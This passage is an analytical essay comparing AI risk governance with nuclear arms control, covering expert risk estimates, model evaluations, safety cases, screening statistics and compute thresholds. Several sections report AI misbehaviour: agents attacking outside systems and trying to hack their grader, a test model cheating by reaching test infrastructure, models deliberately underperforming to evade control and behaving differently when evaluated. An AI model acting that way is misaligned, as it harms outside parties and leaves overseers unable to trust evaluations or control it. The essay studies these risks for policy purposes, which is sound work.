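Before 1945 physicists had no such certainty. Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine" in 1933. Even after the discovery of fission in 1938, many physicists thought a bomb would need tonnes of uranium, too much for an aircraft to carry. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Birmingham, calculated that about a kilogram of pure uranium-235 might be enough. They were right that a bomb was practical, but their estimate was far too low. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium. In 1945 Admiral William Leahy, President Truman's chief of staff, still predicted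 that the bomb would never go off.

In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a nuclear explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and that the reaction might spread around the world. Hans Bethe calculated that the burning air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could supply it, so the reaction would die out. Teller and two colleagues later reached the same conclusion in a fuller report. Because of wartime secrecy, only a few physicists could check the work before the first test. Somewhat like an AI developer today, they had to decide whether an experiment could end the world before anyone had run it. But Bethe could compare two physical quantities, the energy gained and the energy lost, and nobody has found a similar pair for AI.

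Bomb designers kept making mistakes. In 1954 the American test called Castle Bravo released about 15 megatons instead of the expected six or so, because its designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. Scientists also still argue about nuclear winter, the cooling and crop failures that might follow if burning cities filled the upper atmosphere with soot. *Today’s AI Threat*, an essay from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation, proposes nuclear winter as a better model for AI than a nuclear strike, since AI could also do its damage through a slow and unpredictable chain of disruptions. The comparison fits the essay's own examples, disinformation and political polarisation, better than it fits a terrorist who uses a model to design a pathogen.

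Experts disagree much more about whether anyone will use nuclear weapons. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar's office surveyed about 80 security specialists on the chance of a nuclear attack anywhere in the world within ten years. Their average answer was 29 per cent. No attack came, but this hardly refutes their estimate, because an event with a 29 per cent chance usually doesn't happen.

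The non-proliferation system could work without an estimate of how likely a bomb was to be used. A state that promised not to build a bomb breaks its promise by building one, whether or not it would ever use it. Inspectors therefore need to know what the device does, which they can determine from physics, but not how likely war is. Anyone judging an AI project is uncertain about both what the system would do and how it would be used.

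### Four questions about an AI project

The danger of an AI project depends on what the system can do, what it tends to do without being told, who will use it, and how well everyone else can defend themselves. Catastrophic misuse and loss of control both require a capable enough system and defences that fail. Misuse also requires that someone who wants to do harm gets hold of the system, while loss of control requires that the system tends to act against its operators' wishes.

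Each of these chains multiplies three probabilities, so disagreements multiply too. If one analyst's estimate of each probability is three times another's, their final answers differ by a factor of 27. Two careful people can therefore be fairly close on each question and still disagree about whether to worry.

The evidence is best on capability, because testers can set a model a task and see whether it succeeds. AISI, the British institute whose hacking tests measured the gap between open and closed models, had studied more than 30 frontier systems when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. People can also predict test results fairly well a year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was mostly accurate on five tests related to AI research.

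Forecasters differ more over longer periods. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when a model would succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median answers of 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests) and 2037 among the public. By late 2026 models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day, so even the 2028 forecast may be too late.

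A system's tendencies are harder to measure, and much of the evidence comes from accidents. In the summer of 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked outside computer systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that the agents chose targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was minimal. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but he adds that similar, less severe incidents happened at his own company.

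Outsiders learned about the incident late. According to the chronology in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of July, and in August an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, showed that things had been much worse than that account implied. The three writers are campaigners who expect superhuman AI to kill everyone, so their wording needs some discounting. But the dates matter for judging projects from outside, because for about two months only the developer was in a position to assess the danger.

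In a smaller incident at AISI, staff accidentally set up a hacking test that was impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach the test's infrastructure. This set off a security alert, though AISI reports no damage or leak. These cases show that models sometimes pursue a goal by means their operators never approved, but not how often this happens or whether a more capable model would do it more.

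Evidence about users is strongest for hacking, where cheap open models can already turn published fixes into working attacks and where, in Lambert's view, the risks began to materialise in October 2026. For biological weapons, the people who would do the most harm have strong reasons to stay hidden, so the absence of an attack is little evidence of how many are trying. A developer can also limit what users get from a closed model. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement, reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. That will put off a casual user but not a determined group, and the testers found some way around the safeguards of every system they tested.

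The evidence is weakest for society's defences, because only an attack really tests them. The patching effort of autumn 2026 was such a test for software. There has been no comparable test of defences against an AI-designed pathogen or a group of agents that resists being shut down.

### What the experts estimate

The most widely quoted estimate of AI risk comes from a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave the probability that advances in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that 1,321 researchers answered this version of the question. Their median was 5 per cent and their mean 16.2 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent. The mean is much higher than the median because a minority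 gave very high figures. The organisers repeated the survey in 2024 but had not released the results by October 2025, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 5 per cent figure therefore predates the agents and incidents of 2026.

A newer study covers a nearer and smaller disaster. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons and could change their own. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, from a list of 24 kinds, by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

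If governments and companies carried on as they were, the experts gave AI systems with dangerous capabilities an average 21.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and weapons and cyberattacks 21.0 per cent. Both figures fell to 12 per cent when the experts assumed practical, cost-effective safety measures. This suggests that they think such measures would help, although each may have imagined different ones.

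The experts differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe. The 95 per cent interval around the 21.5 per cent figure is narrow, at 16.9 to 26.4, but it measures only how precisely the researchers know the panel's average. Saeri and colleagues also warn that people who volunteer for such a study may be unusually worried. Of the 826 experts they invited directly or through colleagues, 163 took part, and others volunteered.

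Estimates of catastrophic risk depend heavily on how catastrophe is defined. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths, where estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent. A headline about "catastrophic risk" can refer to a loss of $100 billion, which is a very bad year for insurers, or to 800 million deaths, which would be about a tenth of humanity.

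Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a poll of the audience at a Harvard event, using almost the same question as the 2023 survey. The median answer fell in the band from 40 to 60 per cent. Several prominent researchers also gave their views in September 2026. Anthropic's head of alignment science put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, in a post covered by CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10 per cent for extinction, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano gave no number but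 saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. These researchers know the systems well, but journalists quoted them because their views were alarming, so they are not a representative sample of any group.

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such percentages aren't based on data and only sound scientific. She is right that nobody can calculate them from past cases. Nobody can calculate the odds of nuclear war that way either, and people still have to make decisions about it. The percentages are useful as a record of how worried informed people are and how much they disagree, but an inspector can't use them to decide which project to stop.

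Agreement among chatbots would be an even worse guide. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models, and the middle 90 per cent of their answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a far narrower range than the researchers gave. Kauk thinks the models' answers probably reflect their training data, including published polls. An official who consulted several models might wrongly conclude that human experts agree.

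Turning a figure for the whole field into a figure for one project takes another step. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats catastrophe as a hazard that adds up as developers train stronger models. A total hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of

1 − e^(−H).

The paper gives the example of a 75 per cent chance of losing control during a full-speed run to far more capable AI, which corresponds to a total hazard of H = 1.386. If the run consists of ten equal steps in capability, each step has a hazard of about 0.139, or a 13 per cent chance of catastrophe. Someone who puts the total risk at 5 per cent would give each step only about 0.5 per cent. People holding these two estimates would judge the next frontier model very differently, even if they agreed about its test results.

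Perhaps for this reason, researchers agree more on policy than on probability. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. If the loss would be permanent, someone who puts the risk at 2 per cent can support that as readily as someone who puts it at 50 per cent.

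### Testing a model and arguing that it is safe

Arms inspectors can often settle disputes by taking a measurement. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the SS-20 but not the SS-25, and inspectors told them apart with a neutron detector. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable way to detect an AI system's harmful effects in advance. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings, but they cannot yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

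Developers and government institutes rely on capability evaluations instead. Testers pick a threat, such as an attack on a company's network, and work out which tasks a human attacker would have to complete. They turn those tasks into scored exercises, then give the model tools and repeated attempts. Good testers also adjust the prompts, or train the model a little further, to bring out its full ability. They compare the result with human performance or with a threshold above which the developer has promised stronger protection. They test the safeguards separately, by trying to break them. To study a model's tendencies, testers give it an opportunity to misbehave and watch what it does.

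A high score on a capability test is strong evidence that a model can do something, but a low score is much weaker evidence that it can't. Someone with better tools, or with the weights and a small training budget, may later get more out of the model than the testers did. A model can also hide what it can do. AISI found in 2025 that models could deliberately underperform when told to, according to *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS. A developer who wanted to pass an inspection could presumably tell its model to do this.

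Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that recent models can also recognise an evaluation and adjust their behaviour, and that access to the weights and training records does not solve this. Nuclear inspectors don't face this problem, because uranium doesn't change when it is inspected. AISI uses an automated monitor to look for cheating during its tests, but treats the number of cases found as a minimum because the monitor may miss some.

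Even an honest test could miss rare behaviour. If a model behaves well in all of n independent trials, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 1,000 clean trials, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent. At that rate, a model used a million times a day would fail about 3,000 times a day. To rule out a failure rate above one in a million with the same confidence, testers would need about three million clean trials that closely resemble real use.

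Because no single test is enough, some developers write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear power stations and offshore oil platforms have long had to produce them. The writer starts with a claim, such as that releasing a certain model will not lead to a catastrophic cyberattack, and breaks it into smaller claims until a reviewer can check the evidence for each one. For AI, the central claim is usually that the model cannot cause the harm, that safeguards would prevent it, or that the model would not try to cause it. A reviewer can then challenge the weakest claim instead of arguing about whether the model is "safe" in general.

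As models improve, developers can less often claim that a system lacks the ability to do harm, so their safety arguments depend more on monitoring it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls monitorability, roughly how well overseers can spot what a model is doing, a core pillar of the company's safety cases. OpenAI has so far relied partly on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but it expects this to get harder as models become more intelligent. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026) that, in AISI's own testing, frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, in some respects faster than AISI had anticipated. A safety case that was sound for last year's model may therefore fail for its successor.

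### A thousand projects, ten of them dangerous

Suppose inspectors screen 1,000 AI projects, of which 10 are dangerous, using a test more accurate than anyone can promise for AI today. The test catches 90 per cent of the dangerous projects and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 49.5 | 58.5 |
| Cleared | 1 | 940.5 | 941.5 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

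The test flags about 59 projects, of which only nine are dangerous, and wrongly certifies one other dangerous project as safe. A flagged project thus has only about a 15 per cent chance of being dangerous, although the test is right about 95 per cent of the time overall. This is because harmless projects are so common that even a small error rate among them produces more flags than all the dangerous projects do.

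An agency that shut down every project it flagged would be wrong roughly five times out of six. Companies would sue, governments would suspect that rivals were using the inspectors against them, and developers would learn to hide work they might otherwise have declared. The nine truly dangerous projects could easily defend themselves by pointing out that most of the accused were innocent.

Testing the flagged projects again would help. If the second test is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, it leaves about eight dangerous projects and two or three harmless ones, so a project flagged twice has a 77 per cent chance of being dangerous. However, the two tests together miss about two dangerous projects instead of one. Retesting would help less in practice, because a project that looks suspicious to one team for a harmless reason will often look suspicious to the next.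 The people running dangerous projects may also evade the test on purpose. If the first test catches only half of the dangerous projects, the chance that a project it flags is dangerous drops from 15 per cent to 9.

Inspectors can make a flag more reliable by choosing whom to test. If they screened only five frontier developers, one of which had a dangerous project, a flag from the same test would be right about 82 per cent of the time. This is another reason to begin with the few most advanced developers, at least for dangers that only the most capable systems pose.

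The right bar for action also depends on the cost of each mistake. Let M be the cost of leaving a dangerous project alone and F the cost of stopping a harmless one. If p is the probability that the project is dangerous, stopping it is worthwhile when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means when

p > F / (F + M).

If missing a dangerous project is as bad as stopping a safe one, inspectors should act only when p is above 50 per cent, and no project flagged once qualifies. If a miss is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to about 9 per cent and they should stop all 59 of those projects. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is about 0.1 per cent. Even the cleared projects are then too risky, because one in 941 of them is dangerous, so the test no longer affects the decision. People who treat extinction as almost infinitely bad face the same problem, since their reasoning would stop every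 project that carried any risk.

How strict the test should be also depends on how much harm a missed dangerous project does compared with a false alarm. Suppose inspectors make the test stricter, so that it catches 99 per cent of dangerous projects but wrongly flags 20 per cent of the rest. On average, they catch 0.9 more dangerous projects and raise 148.5 more false alarms. The change is worth making only if a miss does more than 165 times as much harm as a false alarm. That may well be true if a false alarm means a week of extra questions, but it is much less likely if it means closing a company.

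### Caution and coercion

Amodei thinks the uncertainty calls for caution. He fears that within six to twelve months of his essay, a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could take over much of the internet. He therefore wants developers to advance more slowly and to give outside evaluators employee-like access, which Anthropic has committed to doing. Saeri and colleagues add that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Waiting for better evidence is a poor strategy if that evidence might come only from a catastrophe.

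A delay helps only if developers use it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* treats the danger of advancing the frontier as depending on how far capability moves, not how fast, so going slower spreads the same danger over more months unless safety research improves in the meantime. Amodei accepts that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn from them how dangerous ones fail. He believes that one or two extra years now would greatly reduce the risk. Much of his argument depends on this prediction, which is about research nobody has done yet.

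Opponents reply that people who can't tell which projects are dangerous should not force others to stop. Governments have acted on false alarms even about nuclear weapons, where they had inspectors and a material they could measure. In March 2003 the IAEA reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded later that month, partly on the grounds that Iraq had revived it, and found no active programme. With AI the evidence would usually be weaker, and the accused might sincerely believe that the project was safe. Until governments agree on a limit that outsiders can check, it will also be hard to tell whether an accusation is sincere or an attempt to hold back a competitor.

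This is a strong objection to force, but it has little bearing on milder measures. The size of F in the formula depends on what inspectors do to a harmless project. Sending evaluators into a harmless company wastes some time and money. If that does a thousandth as much harm as missing a dangerous project, a visit is justified when the probability of danger is about 0.1 per cent, and uncertainty is a good reason to make many visits. Wrongly attacking a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a war as bad as the catastrophe the attack was meant to prevent. Justifying an attack therefore requires a probability of 50 per cent or higher, far above the 15 per cent that a single flag provides.

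## Setting the limit a project must not cross

Tests give inspectors a probability that a project is dangerous, but negotiators can't write a probability into a treaty. They need a proxy for danger that outsiders can measure. For nuclear material, they chose a state's uranium enrichment level and its stock of fissile material.

### The nuclear limits

Uranium is highly enriched when at least 20 per cent of it is uranium-235. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics*, all highly enriched uranium could be used in a weapon, given enough of it and enough skill. A 20 per cent limit gives less warning than the gap between 20 per cent and the 90 per cent of weapons-grade uranium suggests, because enriching natural uranium to 20 per cent takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach 90. Most of the effort goes into removing uranium-238 at the start.

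The limit on weight is the "significant quantity", which the IAEA defines as roughly the amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded" (quoted in Moore, 2025, *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*). The amount allows for losses in manufacture. The IAEA's table, reproduced by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent. Holding more than this breaks no rule. Japan, for example, has tonnes of plutonium under IAEA inspection. Inspectors use the figures to decide how often to visit, so that nobody can divert a significant quantity between visits.

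These numbers are fairly stable because they depend on physics. A lump of plutonium sustains a chain reaction if enough of the neutrons released by each splitting nucleus hit another nucleus before they escape, and no competitor can change the properties of plutonium. Designers can use less by compressing the metal, since doubling its density cuts the mass required to about a quarter. But compression is hard to achieve and has limits, and the IAEA still uses the values in its 1980 glossary.

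Stable values can still be wrong. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an argument that the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too high. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. Moore explains that if the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often. The agency is chronically short of money, so its members treat the number as a political matter.

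The line between peaceful and military use is even less natural. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, rejects the common claim that nuclear technology has a hard line and AI lacks one. She finds that most proliferation crises were disputes about where the line lay, and that governments adopted the instruments they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable. Iran and the United States argued for years over whether a state that has renounced the bomb may enrich uranium at all. Their 2015 deal capped Iran's enrichment at 3.67 per cent for 15 years, and bargaining influenced that figure as much as physics did.

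AI negotiators can therefore set a limit before anyone discovers a natural boundary, but they need to base it on a quantity that will keep its meaning for longer than the negotiations last.

### Counting operations

Most AI rules use training compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule: compare a quantity with a set value, and give more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. The quantity here is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. For a language model, a good approximation is

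operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens,

where tokens are the fragments of words in the training text. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, so training it took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

That puts it above the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and requires its developer to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model. These rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, 2026). The European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their market access and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Amendments that took effect in July postponed the rules for many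 high-risk uses but left those for general-purpose models on schedule, according to the National Law Review. By November the Commission had begun its first enforcement actions. Its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes requests to OpenAI and Anthropic for details of every case in which a model had breached containment.

California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) says the total includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and adds a category for large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. President Biden's 2023 executive order also used 10^26,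 but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

None of these rules forbids a developer from crossing the threshold. Like a significant quantity of nuclear material, the threshold only triggers scrutiny. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a possible international regime that would go further by using compute thresholds to restrain the training of catastrophically dangerous models, but no government has adopted one.

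A big practical advantage of compute is that a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. Outsiders can estimate the total from the number of chips and how long they run. In Europe, however, the most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter asking the EU to build the capacity to verify declared compute and test results.

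A limit based on training compute misses several ways to make a model more capable. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing threshold covers inference, the computing a model does when people use it, although a model given more of it can often solve harder problems. Drawing on work by Pistillo and Villalobos, it lists three other ways to reach frontier ability with a training run below the threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and expanding an already trained model. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Developers can also use distillation, which trains a small model on a large one's outputs. In an early case described in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the small model kept 97 per cent of the large one's ability with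 3 per cent of the compute.

Specialised models can also fall below the compute threshold. ESM3, a protein model, took about 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of the European threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could regulate it anyway, because Article 51 of the Act lets officials designate a model whose capabilities or impact match those of models above the threshold. This power is sensible, but officials can use it only on models they know about.

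### How a fixed limit decays

The computing needed for a given capability falls as algorithms and data improve. If it falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that first took C operations will take

C / r^t

after t years. Suppose r is 3 and a model took 10^26 operations, which puts it right at California's line. Two years later a developer can match it with 10^26 / 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25. California's limit no longer catches the new model, although it is just as capable as the old one. About five weeks after that, a developer could match it from below the European line too.

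A threefold fall is probably too low an estimate. In February 2026 Anson Ho of Epoch AI gave a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate lies between twofold and fiftyfold.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Operations needed after two years | Time for 10^26 to fall to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
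| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1 year |
| 50-fold | 4.0 × 10^22 | 7 months |

Ho puts little trust in any single figure, because developers often keep their compute secret and tests become too easy for new models before anyone can measure a long trend. The estimates he collected for the main phase of training range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found a two- to sixfold improvement. MIRI's high estimate, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, is based on which models reached each level of ability with the least compute. That is the right thing to measure for a limit, since the worry is that someone will repeat a known result with little compute. But the 60-fold figure is an average across those levels that uses subjective weights.

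Small projects may gain less than these averages imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 could have come from two changes that help more as training runs get larger. In its experiments, a modern design beat an older one by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 operations and by 26 at 3 × 10^16. If the pattern holds at the frontier, where runs use about ten orders of magnitude more operations, a limit would stay effective longer against a group with few chips than against a large company. Distillation has the opposite effect, because it lets the small group train on the outputs of a model from someone else's large run.

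Meanwhile, the computing used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A government that wants its limit to catch only the most advanced models would have to raise it fivefold every year. If Ho is right, a government that wants to keep catching one fixed, dangerous capability would have to lower its limit tenfold every year. Starting from 10^26, after two years the two limits would be 2.5 × 10^27 and 10^24, a 2,500-fold difference.

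No single threshold can both single out the leading companies and catch every dangerous model, which makes the European argument about "updating" the threshold rather confusing. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pushed for a higher one to ease the burden on local firms. That would suit a law aimed at the leading companies, but it would also let through more cheap copies of whatever dangerous model those companies built the year before.

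### Capability, money, research and purpose

A limit on measured capability avoids this decay, because it applies to a dangerous model however little compute was used to train it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares the limits that some companies have already set for AI that speeds up AI research. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", while Anthropic's is a doubling of the rate of progress. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, and doubling the rate would fit two years of gains into one, for an 81-fold gain. The paper proposes a common threshold, which would be checked by fitting a trend to each company's past scores on Epoch AI's capability index and looking for a departure from it. Outsiders could do much of this from published scores,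 but they would see the acceleration only after it had begun.

The main weakness of any capability limit is late detection. Developers and government evaluators can test for a capability only once a model has it, and by then the model can be stolen. *The Closing Window* calls the verifiable deletion of a model's weights an unsolved problem, so a developer that crossed the limit by accident could not prove it had deleted the model. Compute limits apply before anyone has built the model. Evaluators also have to decide which test score is too high, and nobody has a reliable way to convert a score into a level of risk.

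Spending is easier to check because auditors already read company accounts. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, included a threshold of $100 million in training costs. Such a rule covers companies that can afford to comply and exempts students. It misses government laboratories that keep their budgets secret, and a company can avoid it by splitting a project among several subsidiaries. A revenue test like SB 53's also misses a start-up that has raised billions from investors but has nothing to sell yet. Spending limits become outdated even faster than compute limits because hardware also gets cheaper, by a factor of about 1.3 a year according to figures in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

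Governments could instead restrict types of research. *The Closing Window* argues that they would have to do this to hold AI back for more than a few months, because new methods would keep making the compute threshold less effective. Inspectors would keep track of researchers and interview them about their work. Few people can advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit them for a secret programme without being noticed. But a method that makes training cheaper would help both a hospital and a reckless developer, so banning it would affect both. States that keep inspectors out of military data centres would probably keep them out of classified research too. Tracking and interviewing researchers will also reveal much less if AI can do the research.

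The last candidate is intended use, which governs much of the EU's law. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine prohibited practices, among them social scoring, and many "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications. Ordinary regulators can check a system that people use openly. But *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that while a tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk because of its purpose, the general model underneath may become dangerous during training, before it has any particular purpose. A test of intended use also misses loss of control, which no one intends, and a selfish actor can lie about what a system is for.

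Compute is the best first filter for stopping catastrophic projects, and capability is the best second one. Revenue can help decide who should do the paperwork, but it is a poor measure of danger.

### Benign work, and value that comes in degrees

Kahn and Horowitz argue in AI Frontiers that AI is general-purpose. If the same model can write tax software and help with a cyberattack, any limit on the model also restricts the tax software. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 operations, and people use them mainly for everyday work such as writing code and making videos. Banning every model above that threshold would do a lot of harm for each dangerous project it stopped.

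The burden a limit imposes depends on what crossing it triggers. If a project that crosses it must only file a safety report, a company that can pay for a frontier training run can pay for the report too. Most AI work is far below the limit, including a student's use of a downloaded model and nearly every program that reads medical scans. Nuclear limits also affected harmless work. Many research reactors used to run on highly enriched uranium, and since 1978 the United States has helped their operators switch to fuel enriched to below 20 per cent, which usually serves the same scientific purpose.

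Something similar might work for AI if smaller models could do most of the useful work. Kahn and Horowitz draw the opposite conclusion from a version of this possibility. If open models that trail the frontier are good enough for most business uses, they may also be good enough for most criminal and military ones, in which case limiting frontier models would prevent very little harm. Kahn and Horowitz are probably right about ordinary crime. It is less clear that they are right about catastrophic uses, which may require abilities that only frontier models have, at least until other models catch up.

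A limit can be set for AI even if its value comes in degrees and there is no single point to guard, as their second argument implies. Enrichment is also a matter of degree, and uranium at 19 per cent differs very little from uranium at 21, yet the line between low and highly enriched uranium is set at 20. Drivers likewise accept speed limits, although nothing special happens at the exact speed chosen.

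The argument is a bigger problem for enforcement. Governments could treat a small breach of the nuclear rules as serious because it might lead to a bomb. If a developer exceeds an AI limit by 10 per cent, the extra danger may be tiny, and few governments would risk a confrontation over it. The developer can then exceed it by another 10 per cent the next year.

Very advanced AI might supply the missing point, as Kahn and Horowitz concede in the case of superintelligence. The most likely mechanism is AI that does AI research. In the standard model, which Ho describes, economists estimate how many times AI software doubles in efficiency when research effort doubles. Once AI does the research, better software also means more research effort, so the process feeds on itself. If that number is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the one before and progress explodes. If it is below 1, each doubling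 takes longer and the process fizzles out. Existing estimates fall on both sides of 1. Ho adds that software progress may need ever larger training runs to pay off, which would slow the process.

So there may be a threshold, and the first project to cross it could pull away from everyone else. *The Closing Window* admits that no one knows how to measure whether a system could set off such a process, and that people may learn where the threshold was only after passing it. This uncertainty is a good reason to set the limit well below the likely danger zone. It also means that the first developer to reach the limit will be able to argue plausibly that crossing it would not have caused anything terrible.

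### Revising the limit

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes keeping a limit based on compute and using capability tests to update it. Officials would choose a capability they fear and find the smallest amount of compute, C, that anyone has used to achieve it. The limit must stay low enough until the next review, so if reviews are t years apart and the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, it should be no higher than C / r^t.

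Suppose C is 10^26. With a review every six months and Ho's tenfold rate, the limit should start at about 3.2 × 10^25. If the rate is fiftyfold, it should start at about 1.4 × 10^25. With yearly reviews, the figures drop to 10^25 and 2 × 10^24. Frequent reviews therefore reduce the harm from misjudging the rate and let officials leave more harmless work alone.

Regulators need the power to act that quickly, but so far they have shown little sign of using it. Article 51 requires the Commission to keep its criteria in line with advancing technology, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025). But Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that the Commission had not committed to changing its threshold, which reflected 2023 technology, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. The IAEA's members have not changed their own numbers since 1980, but plutonium, unlike AI,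 does not become more potent each year.

An international cap would also need a way to be loosened. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at treaties on arms, the climate and the ozone layer and found that none specified when its purpose would be fulfilled and the restrictions could end. The difficulty is that conditions that track the danger more accurately are harder to verify. Everyone can tell when a fixed date has arrived, but AI may be no safer by then, and developers could spend the last months preparing to race ahead. A panel of experts could follow the danger more closely, but governments might dispute its verdict. Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out the conditions for going further. He also notes that a cap on compute would not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms would keep improving models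 that stay under the cap.

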